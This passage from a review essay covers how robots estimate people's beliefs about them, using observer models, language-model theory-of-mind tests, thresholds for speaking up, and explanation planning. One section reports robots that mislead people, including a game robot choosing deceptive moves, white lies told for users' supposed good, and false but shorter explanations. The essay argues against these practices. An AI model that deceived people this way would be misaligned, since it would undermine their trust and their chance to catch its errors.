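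Participants were less reliable about how the robots learned. One thought that the cleaning robot had divided the room into four quadrants and worked through them, but its algorithm only kept a score for each move from each square. Others correctly described trial and error. Everyone had read an introduction to this kind of machine learning, but the researchers counted only eight explicit references to it among 1,105 statements. In the second study, the researchers asked about each of the four themes separately, so the results can't show which ones people would have thought of unprompted. They also explained the robots' objectives and rewards in advance, which left people less room to be wrong about the goals.

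In most observer models, the robot acts more or less efficiently towards a fixed aim. These viewers also considered that the robot might not yet know what it was doing, and a robot that leaves out this possibility can misjudge what people believe about it. Suppose the cup-carrying robot is new and Ben thinks it equally likely to prefer caution, to prefer speed or to be trying things out. As before, it carries a cup slowly with probability 0.9 if it prefers caution and 0.3 if it prefers speed, and it does so with probability 0.5 if it is trying things out. After one slow carry and one fast one, Ben gives caution a probability of 0.16, speed 0.38 and trying things out 0.45. A robot whose observer model includes only the first two possibilities would estimate that he gives speed a probability of 0.70.

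### Predicting broad patterns

People may also predict robots less precisely than observer models assume. Parekh and colleagues assume that a driver thinks "that car is merging" rather than predicting its exact steering angles, and they train a neural network to learn such broad patterns from past interactions. Huang and colleagues' approximate observers also allow for drives that look alike, but they use a measure of similarity chosen by their designers.

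The network is an autoencoder, which compresses its input into a short code and then uses the code to produce an output. It works in two stages:

1. The encoder takes the recent movements of the person and the robot and turns them into a few numbers, each of which can have only a few values. Three numbers that can each be −1 or 1 allow 2³ = 8 codes.
2. The decoder takes the code and the current positions of the person and the robot, and predicts the robot's next few actions.

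With so few codes, the network can't store each movement in detail, so each code has to represent a whole type of behaviour. During training, the network must predict what the robot does next and also reconstruct what the robot did from a random earlier point in the same movement. A code that works from both points has to describe something general, such as merging left. Once the robot has the code, it can estimate what the person would expect it to do from any position on the road.

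Parekh and colleagues trained the network on 2,000 simulated interactions on a highway and 2,000 on an obstacle course. It learned codes for merging left, merging right and staying in lane without any labels. The training data recorded only what simulated people and robots did, not what anyone expected. The method therefore learns a coarse description of the robot's own behaviour and relies on that coarseness to make the description resemble a person's expectations.

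To test this, the researchers asked 22 people to predict the robot's movements. In each trial, people watched four complete interactions and the beginning of a fifth, then predicted the robot's next three actions from five different positions. The researchers compared the network, which uses discrete codes, with one baseline, a variational autoencoder trained on the same data but with continuous codes. They measured error as one minus the cosine of the angle between the person's prediction and the model's, which ranges from 0 for the same direction to 2 for opposite directions. The network came closer to people's predictions than the baseline did in both settings (p < 0.01).

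This is good evidence that coarse codes work better than fine ones in this kind of network. It doesn't show that they work better than other observer models, such as a Bayesian observer or a simple rule that the robot will keep going the way it is going. The measure also ignores speed, so a prediction in the right direction at twice the expected speed has an error of 0, even though the difference could matter to a driver in the next lane.

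The network also did better than the baseline on recordings of real traffic at roundabouts and intersections. But it was scored on how well it predicted where a car went, and nobody had asked the other driver what they expected. The method is most useful when a driver expects a car to leave the roundabout and it stays on, but this test would count a correct estimate of that expectation as an error.

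The network also can't distinguish a wary driver from a trusting one the way closed-loop inference tries to. The person's movements are part of its input, but training makes it use them only as far as they help predict the robot, so in effect it has learned an assumed observer.

### Asking a language model

A robot could also use a language model to predict how a person would see its behaviour. Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction*, tried this with GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 in 20 situations, which combined five robot tasks with four types of behaviour: explicable, legible, predictable and obfuscatory (hiding the goal). In one, a robot picks up a block and takes one step to the left. One of its two possible destinations is to the left and the other is to the right, so an observer should find the behaviour legible.

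One hundred people, 20 for each task, also answered the questions. On average, at least 69 per cent answered the yes-or-no question correctly, except in two of the package-delivery situations. GPT-4 also did well, and its performance did not differ significantly from people's, though 20 situations are too few to rule out a difference.

Verma and colleagues then changed the prompts. When they added a label on the robot reading "Not a Legible Agent", along with details meant to make the label irrelevant, GPT-4's accuracy fell for all four types of behaviour. Another change added that the observer could not see the robot, which made "Can't say" the correct answer, but GPT-4 gave that answer in only one of the 20 situations. It also switched between yes and no when the researchers asked the same question ten times, though this result means less because they had set the randomness of its answers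 to the maximum.

People handled the changes better than the models in the one situation where the researchers tested people. Twenty people watched a video of a real robot picking up the block and stepping left, and 90 per cent called the behaviour legible. When a label was too small to read, 85 per cent still called it legible. When the researchers blurred the robot, 75 per cent chose "Can't say" and the rest chose "No". A version of GPT-4 that could process images responded that it couldn't see the robot acting, but still got the question about legibility wrong.

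The blurred video also shows why a model that stands in for people need not always be right. If a quarter of people say "No", a model that answers "Can't say" every time gives the correct answer but misrepresents those people. To anticipate how people will interpret its behaviour, a robot needs to predict their mistakes too. *Theory of Mind in Action* (Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh, 2025) cites earlier research in which people also failed some altered false-belief tests.

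### Newer models and altered stories

The GPT-4 results are now history. Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, handle altered wording much better. de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote 14 new stories with seven kinds of change to classic tests, in case the models had seen the published versions in training. A correct answer with correct reasoning scored 1, and a near miss 0.5. These are the average scores:

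| Model | Five kinds of change (10 stories) | Two hardest kinds (4 stories) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, with reasoning | 1.00 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Grok-3-mini | 0.90 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Claude, without reasoning | 0.70 | 0 |

All the models failed a story in which Adu puts a flower on a chest and goes out, and Lin moves the flower to a suitcase. Claude recognized "a classic false belief task" and answered that Adu would look on the chest. But Adu will see at once that the flower is gone, because it was on top of the chest. Claude's answer would be right if the flower had been inside. De Haan and colleagues suggest that such changes are obvious only to someone who can picture the scene.

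Robots have to work out what people can see in real rooms, so this weakness matters for them, but they may also be well placed to correct it. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes evidence that explicitly stating what a scene implies resolves many of the errors models make on altered tests. A robot with cameras and a tracker like Dissing and Bolander's could tell the language model that the top of the chest is in plain view.

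*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models on three sets of theory-of-mind questions and found that reasoning did not always help. Reasoning models did better on one set, worse on another and had mixed results on the third, which has beliefs nested up to four deep and characters who deceive. On the third set, the accuracy of OpenAI's o3 fell from 84 per cent at the lowest reasoning effort to 69 per cent at the highest.

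The researchers conclude that long deliberation can hurt accuracy, but a simpler explanation for some of the errors may be that answers were cut off. The researchers limited outputs to 2,048 tokens wherever they could, which is roughly 8,000 characters of English, and DeepSeek-R1's errors on the hardest set clustered between 8,000 and 10,000 characters. Accuracy often rose when the researchers cut the reasoning short and made models answer, which fits either explanation.

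A model may also pass such tests without any special ability to reason about minds. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, examined the internals of two smaller models, mainly Qwen2.5-14B. They found components that respond in the same way to a belief that no longer matches the world and to an out-of-date photograph. They leave open whether the models also have components specific to beliefs. Detecting such mismatches in general would be enough to pass the test about Sally's ball. It may help less with Ana, whose doubts about the robot come from years among delivery carts and not from an outdated picture of the kitchen.

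Nobody appears to have repeated Verma and colleagues' robot task with newer models. A current model's answers would probably reflect that the observer can't see the robot, because the prompt states this explicitly, but that is a guess. The closest studies test whether models can infer what a person wants. Saad and colleagues gave language-model agents and 52 people unclear instructions, such as "Can you get that?", from a simulated partner who needed keys to reach a gem. When given worked examples, agents built on GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 performed about as well as the people.

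*Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human-Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) reports a pilot study with a robot in which interactions averaged 5.2 steps when a language-model planner explicitly inferred the person's goal, and 6.4 when it did not. Neither study asked the language model what the person thought of the robot.

### From people in general to one person

A model could describe people in general perfectly and still predict one person's beliefs poorly. In the transparent-curtain experiment, four people expected the robot to have missed the move and six expected it to have seen it. A model with exactly these proportions would still be right about only six of the ten. In the distraction experiment, a model that always predicted that the person expected the tricked robot to fail would be right 81 per cent of the time. But it would be wrong about everyone who credited the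 robot with seeing through the trick, and these were the people who played the later game differently.

Brooks and Szafir's 45 per cent isn't directly comparable with the fixed prediction's 81 per cent, because their method told individuals apart by how they moved, while the fixed prediction is the same for everyone.

Language models have the same limitation when they stand in for people. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) cites studies in which simulated answers resembled human answers on average, but not in their spread or in the differences between subgroups. *When Robots Rate Their Own Interactions* (2026) lists further problems with using language models as proxies, including a bias towards positive answers and difficulty predicting individuals. The positive bias would be especially unhelpful to a robot that needs to predict whether Ana is afraid of it.

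People may also judge a machine by different standards than they judge a person. *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026) compared what people expect when they put the same question to an AI and to another person. The expectations differed, and language models' assumptions about their users matched only what people expect from another person. If this carries over to robots, a language model might predict how Ana would react to a waiter with a cup of tea, when the robot needs to know how she would react to a robot with one.

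Language models often fail to predict what people expect, even of the models themselves. In *Expectation Alignment of Language Models for Real-World User Expectations* (2026), users expressed an average of about three expectations each. The strongest model predicted only around 40 per cent of them, even when it could list many more than three.

A language model might do better if the robot told it that Ana works in the hospital, has watched one slow carry and stepped back from the cup. The robot would then have to collect those facts, as it does for open-loop tracking and closed-loop inference. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) describes a persuasion game designed to separate the ability to use such information from the ability to gather it. The model is given the other player's mental state in one condition and has to find it out through conversation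 in the other.

To test a robot's model fairly, researchers would ask each person what they expect of the robot, observe what that person does, and check whether the model predicts both better than always guessing the most common answer. The robot would also have to use the prediction. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), models that correctly describe someone's mental state don't always act accordingly, so a robot could report that Ana expects a spill and still hold out the cup.

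## When an assumption about a person is good enough to act on

No observer model is right about everyone, so a robot has to act on assumptions about the person it is dealing with. An assumption can meet any of three standards: it is true of this person, the robot's evidence about this person supports it, whether or not it is true, or it is known only to hold for most people.

The hospital robot gives way at doors unless it is carrying emergency medicine. Suppose it assumes that Ben knows about this exception. If Ben stood in the corridor during three emergency deliveries yesterday, the assumption is justified, but it is false if he was looking at his phone each time. For a visitor it has never met, the robot has only the general figure for how many people know about the exception. If it assumes that she knows, it may still be right, because a nurse might have mentioned the exception to her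 in the lift.

An overall accuracy figure can hide large differences between groups. Suppose the robot meets 1,000 people, including 100 newcomers. If 900 of the 1,000 know about the exception, but only 60 of the newcomers do, then the assumption that a person knows is right for 90 per cent of people overall but only 60 per cent of newcomers.

### When the robot should speak

Whether 60 per cent is good enough depends on how much worse a misunderstanding would be than an unnecessary announcement. Suppose a misunderstanding at the door counts as 10 units of harm, and the time and attention taken by a short announcement count as 1. If the robot's confidence that the person already understands is *p*, the expected harm of staying silent is 10 × (1 − *p*). The robot should speak when this is more than 1, so whenever *p* is below 0.9. Buehler and Weisswange's planner makes the same kind of comparison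 for mistaken beliefs about the world.

A robot that treats everyone alike has a confidence of exactly 0.9, so by this rule it stays silent. It should have spoken to the newcomers, with whom silence costs an average of 4. If announcements always work, these are the costs for 1,000 meetings:

| Policy | Announcements | Misunderstandings | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay silent with everyone | 0 | 100 | 1,000 |
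| Speak to everyone | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Speak only to newcomers | 100 | 60 | 700 |

Recognizing newcomers saves 300, or 0.3 per meeting, so the robot should use at most 0.3 per meeting to find out who is new. Checking for a staff badge probably falls below that limit, but asking everyone a question probably exceeds it.

The threshold is 1 minus the ratio of the message's penalty to the misunderstanding's penalty. Suppose the message has a penalty of 1. If the robot puts a mug on an unexpected shelf, the person can find it in a few seconds. With a penalty of 2 for that misunderstanding, the threshold is 0.5, and even the 60 per cent figure for newcomers is high enough. If the robot is about to swing a pan of boiling water past someone who might step forward, the penalty for a misunderstanding might be 1,000 and the threshold 0.999. A robot can therefore rely on much weaker assumptions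 for acts that are easy to undo than for movements close to someone's body.

Figures about people in general can rarely support a confidence of 0.999. Even if 1,000 people in a trial all understood the robot, the true rate of misunderstanding could plausibly be as high as 3 in 1,000. To be reasonably sure that the rate was below 1 in 1,000, we would need a trial of about 3,000 people with no misunderstandings, and newcomers would need a separate trial. When the robot works near someone's body, it needs evidence about that person, such as seeing them look at the pan and stop. Otherwise it has to move in a way that does no harm if they misunderstand.

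*Efficient and Trustworthy Social Navigation Via Explicit and Implicit Robot-Human Communication* (Che, Okamura and Sadigh, 2018) applies a similar trade-off to a robot that crosses paths with people. Its planner estimates whether a person thinks the robot will yield, based on how the robot has moved and any signals it has sent to a vibrating device the person wears. The planner penalizes each signal, so the robot signals only when it is unclear who will go first. In simulation, it sent no signal when it started very close to the crossing point or far from it.

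Twelve people tried three versions of the robot. When the robot meant to yield, they walked in front of it 94 per cent of the time if it planned both its motion and its signals, 72 per cent if it planned only its motion, and 33 per cent if it only avoided collisions. When it meant to go first, they walked in front 11, 50 and 55 per cent of the time, in the same order. Average trust was 6.58, 4.58 and 3.33 out of 7, though this came from a single question.

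The planner used the same model of people for everyone, learned from four volunteers, and it suited some participants better than others. When the robot couldn't signal, timid people kept their distance or let it pass. The robot then sometimes had no reason to slow down, even though it was supposed to yield, so these people missed the cue to go first.

### Messages that people misread or ignore

The decision rule assumes that the person understands every message. Che and colleagues made sure of this by teaching people the vibration patterns and testing them beforehand. In *What Does a Meow Mean?*, Chi, Rébola and Malle (2026) studied what happens when nobody explains the signals. In an online study, they showed 315 people over the age of 65 clips of a robotic cat that communicates through sounds, lights and icons on its collar, and asked what the cat might be trying to communicate.

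Across nine messages, the median share of correct answers was 62 per cent, even with lenient marking. It fell to 41 per cent without the icons but rose to 70 per cent without the sounds, so an extra signal can make a message less clear. People understood high-priority messages 84 per cent of the time and low-priority ones 27 per cent, but the high-priority messages also had repeated sounds and more noticeable lights. People did better in a second round, although nobody had told them the right answers.

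If a message works with probability *q*, the threshold in the doorway example falls from 0.9 to 1 − 1/(10*q*), or about 0.84 for a message that works 62 per cent of the time. A newcomer should still get the message, but there is a 0.4 × 0.38 ≈ 0.15 chance that she won't understand even after hearing it. If the penalty for a misunderstanding is 1,000, the expected penalty is still about 150, so the robot should check that she has understood, or stop. The calculation also leaves out people who understood until they misread the message.

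Needless announcements also make people less likely to pay attention to later ones. Suppose each one makes a person 5 per cent less likely to heed the next. After 20 of them, the person is only about 36 per cent as likely to heed an important announcement (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). A robot that applies a fixed penalty of 1 to every announcement doesn't account for this. Sreedharan and colleagues warn that redundant information can annoy people and reduce their trust in the robot.

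Zhang, Knibbe and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding and Communication Effort in Human-Robot Collaboration*, tested when people think a confirmation is worth hearing. Thirty-two people gave instructions to a robot. The robot either confirmed what it had understood or just acted, and its interpretation was either correct or plausible but wrong. Each person did a low-stakes task, stocking grocery shelves, and a simulated high-stakes one, preparing an injection for a critically ill patient.

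People reported the least effort when the robot silently did the right thing. When it silently did the wrong thing, they had to notice the mistake and repair it. In interviews, they tended to see the extra communication as worthwhile when the stakes were high. Their ratings also suggest this, since confirmations added slightly less effort in the medical task. But four of the effects on effort have the same standard error, 0.002, which is implausibly small for 32 people's ratings on a five-point scale. The statistical model probably did not fit properly, so the interviews are better evidence. However, six people said in the interviews that the stakes made no difference to how they felt, because they knew it was a simulation.

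### Explaining a plan when the person's model is unknown

In the doorway example, the person can misunderstand only one thing, but a whole plan can puzzle someone for many reasons, and the robot may not know which applies. Model reconciliation normally relies on knowing the person's model of the robot, but Sreedharan and colleagues also describe what a planner can do when it doesn't know that model.

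The most cautious option is an explanation that works for every model the person might hold. In one example, a commander follows a robot through a damaged building. The robot is unsure what she believes about two passages, whether she thinks it can use its hands, and whether she knows that clearing rubble requires hands. These four uncertainties give 2⁴ = 16 possible models. The planner finds three statements that make the robot's route the best one in all 16. The commander already knew one of them, that clearing rubble requires hands, but the robot couldn't have known that.

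Twenty uncertain facts would allow more than a million models, but the planner needs to check only two. In the most permissive model, every uncertain fact makes the task as easy as possible, and in the most restrictive, as hard as possible. If no plan is better than the robot's in the permissive model, none is better in a stricter one. If the robot's plan also works in the restrictive model, it works in all the others and is therefore the best plan in every model.

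This method depends on identifying the optimal plan. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) points out that no algorithm can always do this for hybrid systems, which combine discrete actions with continuous change, and questions whether an explanation generally needs an optimal plan.

An explanation that covers every model may also be longer than it is worth. Sreedharan and colleagues define an explanation's robustness as the total probability of the models for which it works. Suppose a one-statement explanation has a robustness of 0.9, a three-statement explanation has a robustness of 1, and each statement carries a penalty of 1. If the penalty for a misunderstanding is 10, the short explanation has an expected penalty of 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 2, and the full one has a penalty of 3. If the penalty for a misunderstanding is 100, the short explanation's expected penalty rises to 11, and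 the full one's stays at 3.

The robot can also ask a question to narrow the possibilities. In the same building, it asks the commander whether she knows that a certain path has collapsed. If she does, its plan is already the best in every remaining model, so it has nothing to explain. If she doesn't, it has to give the full explanation.

Suppose asking the commander has a cost of 1 and explaining has a cost of 3. A planner that adds the cost of asking to the costs of both possible answers, 0 for yes and 3 for no, gets 1 + 0 + 3 = 4. This is more than the cost of explaining, so the robot never asks. Sreedharan and colleagues therefore discount the higher-cost answer. With a discount factor of 0.5, the total for asking is 1 + 0 + 1.5 = 2.5, and the robot asks. The factor plays much the same role as the probability that the commander will say no. A robot with evidence about her could use its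 estimate of that probability instead.

A third method doesn't model the person. Designers show people a robot's plans along with different facts about the robot, and the people mark any steps that still make no sense to them. A program learns to predict these judgements. The robot then gives whichever set of facts takes the least effort to communicate among those predicted to make every step make sense. The designers don't need to know why people are puzzled, but they must assume that new users resemble the people who marked the plans. If most of those people were regular users, the predictions may be wrong for newcomers.

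A robot can use an estimate of what someone already knows about it to decide what to mention first. In *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025), participants imagined meeting a robot in a warehouse corridor and asking what it was doing, without knowing its goal. The study compared fixed ways of ordering the steps of the plan with an informative order, for which the robot used a second-order model to estimate how much each statement would tell the person. Participants tended to answer correctly earlier with the informative order.

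### An assistive robot that learns from questions

People's questions can reveal what they believe about a robot. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) uses this in a wheelchair-mounted arm for people with motor impairments. The user steers the arm, and the robot offers to complete actions such as grasping a cup. If it doesn't offer an action they expect, they can ask why. Someone who asks why the robot can't grasp the greenish cup probably thinks it has seen the cup and knows how to pick it up.

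A language model compares the question with the robot's records to find the mistaken belief. The robot may not know that kind of object, may not have detected one in the room, or may never have learned the action. It may know the action but need some condition to be met first, such as an open microwave door. Or the person may be wrong that the action is unavailable. If the robot says the microwave is closed and the person replies that it is open, the robot corrects its record. If it has missed an object, it can suggest moving the wheelchair to get a better view.

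The researchers first tried the system on the real robot, playing the user themselves, and it answered all their questions correctly. They then ran 40 prepared episodes three times each on a digital copy of the robot, which gave 120 outputs.

| What the system had to do | Episodes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Explain whether the robot had located an object | 13 | 100% |
| Explain which condition was not met | 11 | 78.8% |
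| Suggest how to find a missing object | 16 | 78.1% |

Some of the errors came from odd names in the robot's records, which listed a kitchen cabinet by its product name, "ikea_bagganas". The language model sometimes mistook this for an Ikea bag. A dictionary of such names raised accuracy on unmet conditions to 92.4 per cent. A model given the same images but not the robot's records did considerably worse on all three tasks. This is unsurprising, since a photograph of a cup doesn't show whether the robot has detected it.

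Besch and colleagues averaged the marks given by one of the researchers and by the language model that had produced the answers. The two sets of marks were close, but an independent marker would have been better. The results show that the system can usually identify why the robot isn't offering an action. It is still unknown whether users would understand or trust its explanations, and the researchers suggest a user study.

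A question is good evidence about the person who asks it, so this robot needs figures about people in general less. But it gets that evidence only when someone notices a problem. A newcomer who wrongly expects the delivery robot to stop at the door has no reason to ask whether it will.

### Correcting beliefs and planting false ones

A robot that can predict how its behaviour will change people's beliefs about it can also choose behaviour that misleads them. *Manipulating Mental States Through Physical Action* (Gray and Breazeal, 2014) demonstrated this with a game that a person wins by playing the same object as the robot. The robot simulated what the person would see of its possible actions and chose ones that would mislead them about what it was going to play. Of the 113 people who watched videos of the robot's turn, 41 saw this version, and 31 of those chose the wrong object.

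When the researchers revealed the trick, the number of people in this group who wanted the robot on their team rose from 10 to 26. Someone who can fool opponents is a good teammate in such a game, so the increase doesn't mean that people like being deceived. Gray and Breazeal note that the same skill is communication when goals are aligned and deception when they are not. They suggest a cooperative version in which a robot corrects the false beliefs of a person who has too much to keep track of.

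A robot can mislead people for their own good. *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems* (2019) gives the example of a personal assistant that tells white lies to make its user eat healthily. In model reconciliation, an explanation differs from a lie only because every correction to the person's model has to match the robot's own model. If designers drop that requirement, the planner may find a false explanation that is shorter than any true one.

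Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018), in *Algorithms for the Greater Good!*, asked 147 people to judge whether it was acceptable to mislead a teammate in an imagined earthquake rescue. In one case, a rescuer could justify a roundabout route by listing every blocked passage, or more briefly by falsely claiming that one door was blocked. Across the scenarios, people were mostly either clearly for or clearly against the deception, and approval generally fell if the teammate would find out. Sreedharan and colleagues conclude that lay people seem open to deception that is guaranteed to benefit the team. But a robot can't guarantee that benefit outside a questionnaire, and many participants objected even when it was guaranteed.

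One good reason to restrict these models to correcting errors is that the robot may be mistaken. Sreedharan and colleagues point out that if a sensor is faulty, a well-meant lie can do harm, and people may judge the robot more harshly for it than for an honest mistake. A true explanation also gives people a chance to catch the robot's errors, as when the wheelchair user replies that the microwave is open.

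Lies also make honest messages less useful. In the earlier example, Ana thought a cautious robot was 99 times as likely as a hasty one to say it was cautious, so hearing this raised her probability that the robot was cautious from 0.2 to 0.96. Suppose she learns that hasty robots claim to be cautious 20 per cent of the time, to keep people calm, while cautious ones say it 99 per cent of the time. The same sentence now raises her probability only to 0.55, even if this robot has never lied to her.

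The divided opinions in the rescue study are another reason. Even if most people would accept a white lie, a robot can't assume that this person would, and it can't ask about a particular lie without revealing it.

A ban on false statements would not be enough, because people can draw false conclusions from true ones. Sreedharan and colleagues note that when a robot shortens an explanation by relying on what the person doesn't know, this can amount to lying by omission. But a robot can't correct every mistake, so a workable rule might let it leave a mistaken belief alone when correcting it isn't worth the interruption, but forbid it to choose a message or movement because it will make someone's beliefs less accurate. Engineers could partly check this, since the planner already has to predict the effect on those beliefs. There would be exceptions, such as games that people have agreed to play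 or hiding the destination of a valuable delivery from a thief, though a robot that serves tea should seldom need one.

### Comparing the observer models

No study appears to have compared assumed, tracked and inferred observer models with the same people on the same task. Researchers could do this by having people work alongside a robot that hands them hot drinks and sometimes goes first through a doorway. Three versions of the robot would have the same available movements, messages and cost function. The first would assume that everyone started with the same beliefs and saw everything it did. The second would record what each person had seen and heard. The third would keep the same record and also use each person's actions to correct its estimates of their beliefs.

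The participants would have to differ in ways that matter to these models. Researchers could distract some of them during a demonstration, which the tracking robot should detect. They could have others work first with a similar but careless robot and give the new robot no record of it, so that it could infer their wariness only from their behaviour. The study should include newcomers and people who had already spent several sessions with the robot.

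The main measures would be errors, time and trust. Errors would include stepping back from a safe handover and walking into the robot's path. Che and colleagues measured trust, path length instead of time, and whether people passed on the right side, but they used only one observer model. The researchers should also check the robot's estimates directly by asking some participants what they expect it to do, but not all of them, because the questions might change how people behave.

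A fourth robot could give the same messages as the one that infers beliefs, and as often, but at random. This would show whether people benefit from the robot's estimates or just from hearing more. A fifth could use only repair, to test Jung's approach.

If each newcomer met only one version of the robot, the study would need about 150 newcomers per version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 40 to 25 per cent in the share who make an error. It would need fewer if everyone tried every version, but people would carry expectations from one version to the next. To limit this, the study could give the versions different appearances and preferences, and vary the order and pairings between participants.

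If tracking helped the distracted participants and inference added nothing for the wary ones, designers could leave out inference and the extra computation it requires. If inference helped newcomers but all the versions did equally well with experienced users, a robot could start by inferring what each person believes and switch to simpler assumptions once that person had experience with it.
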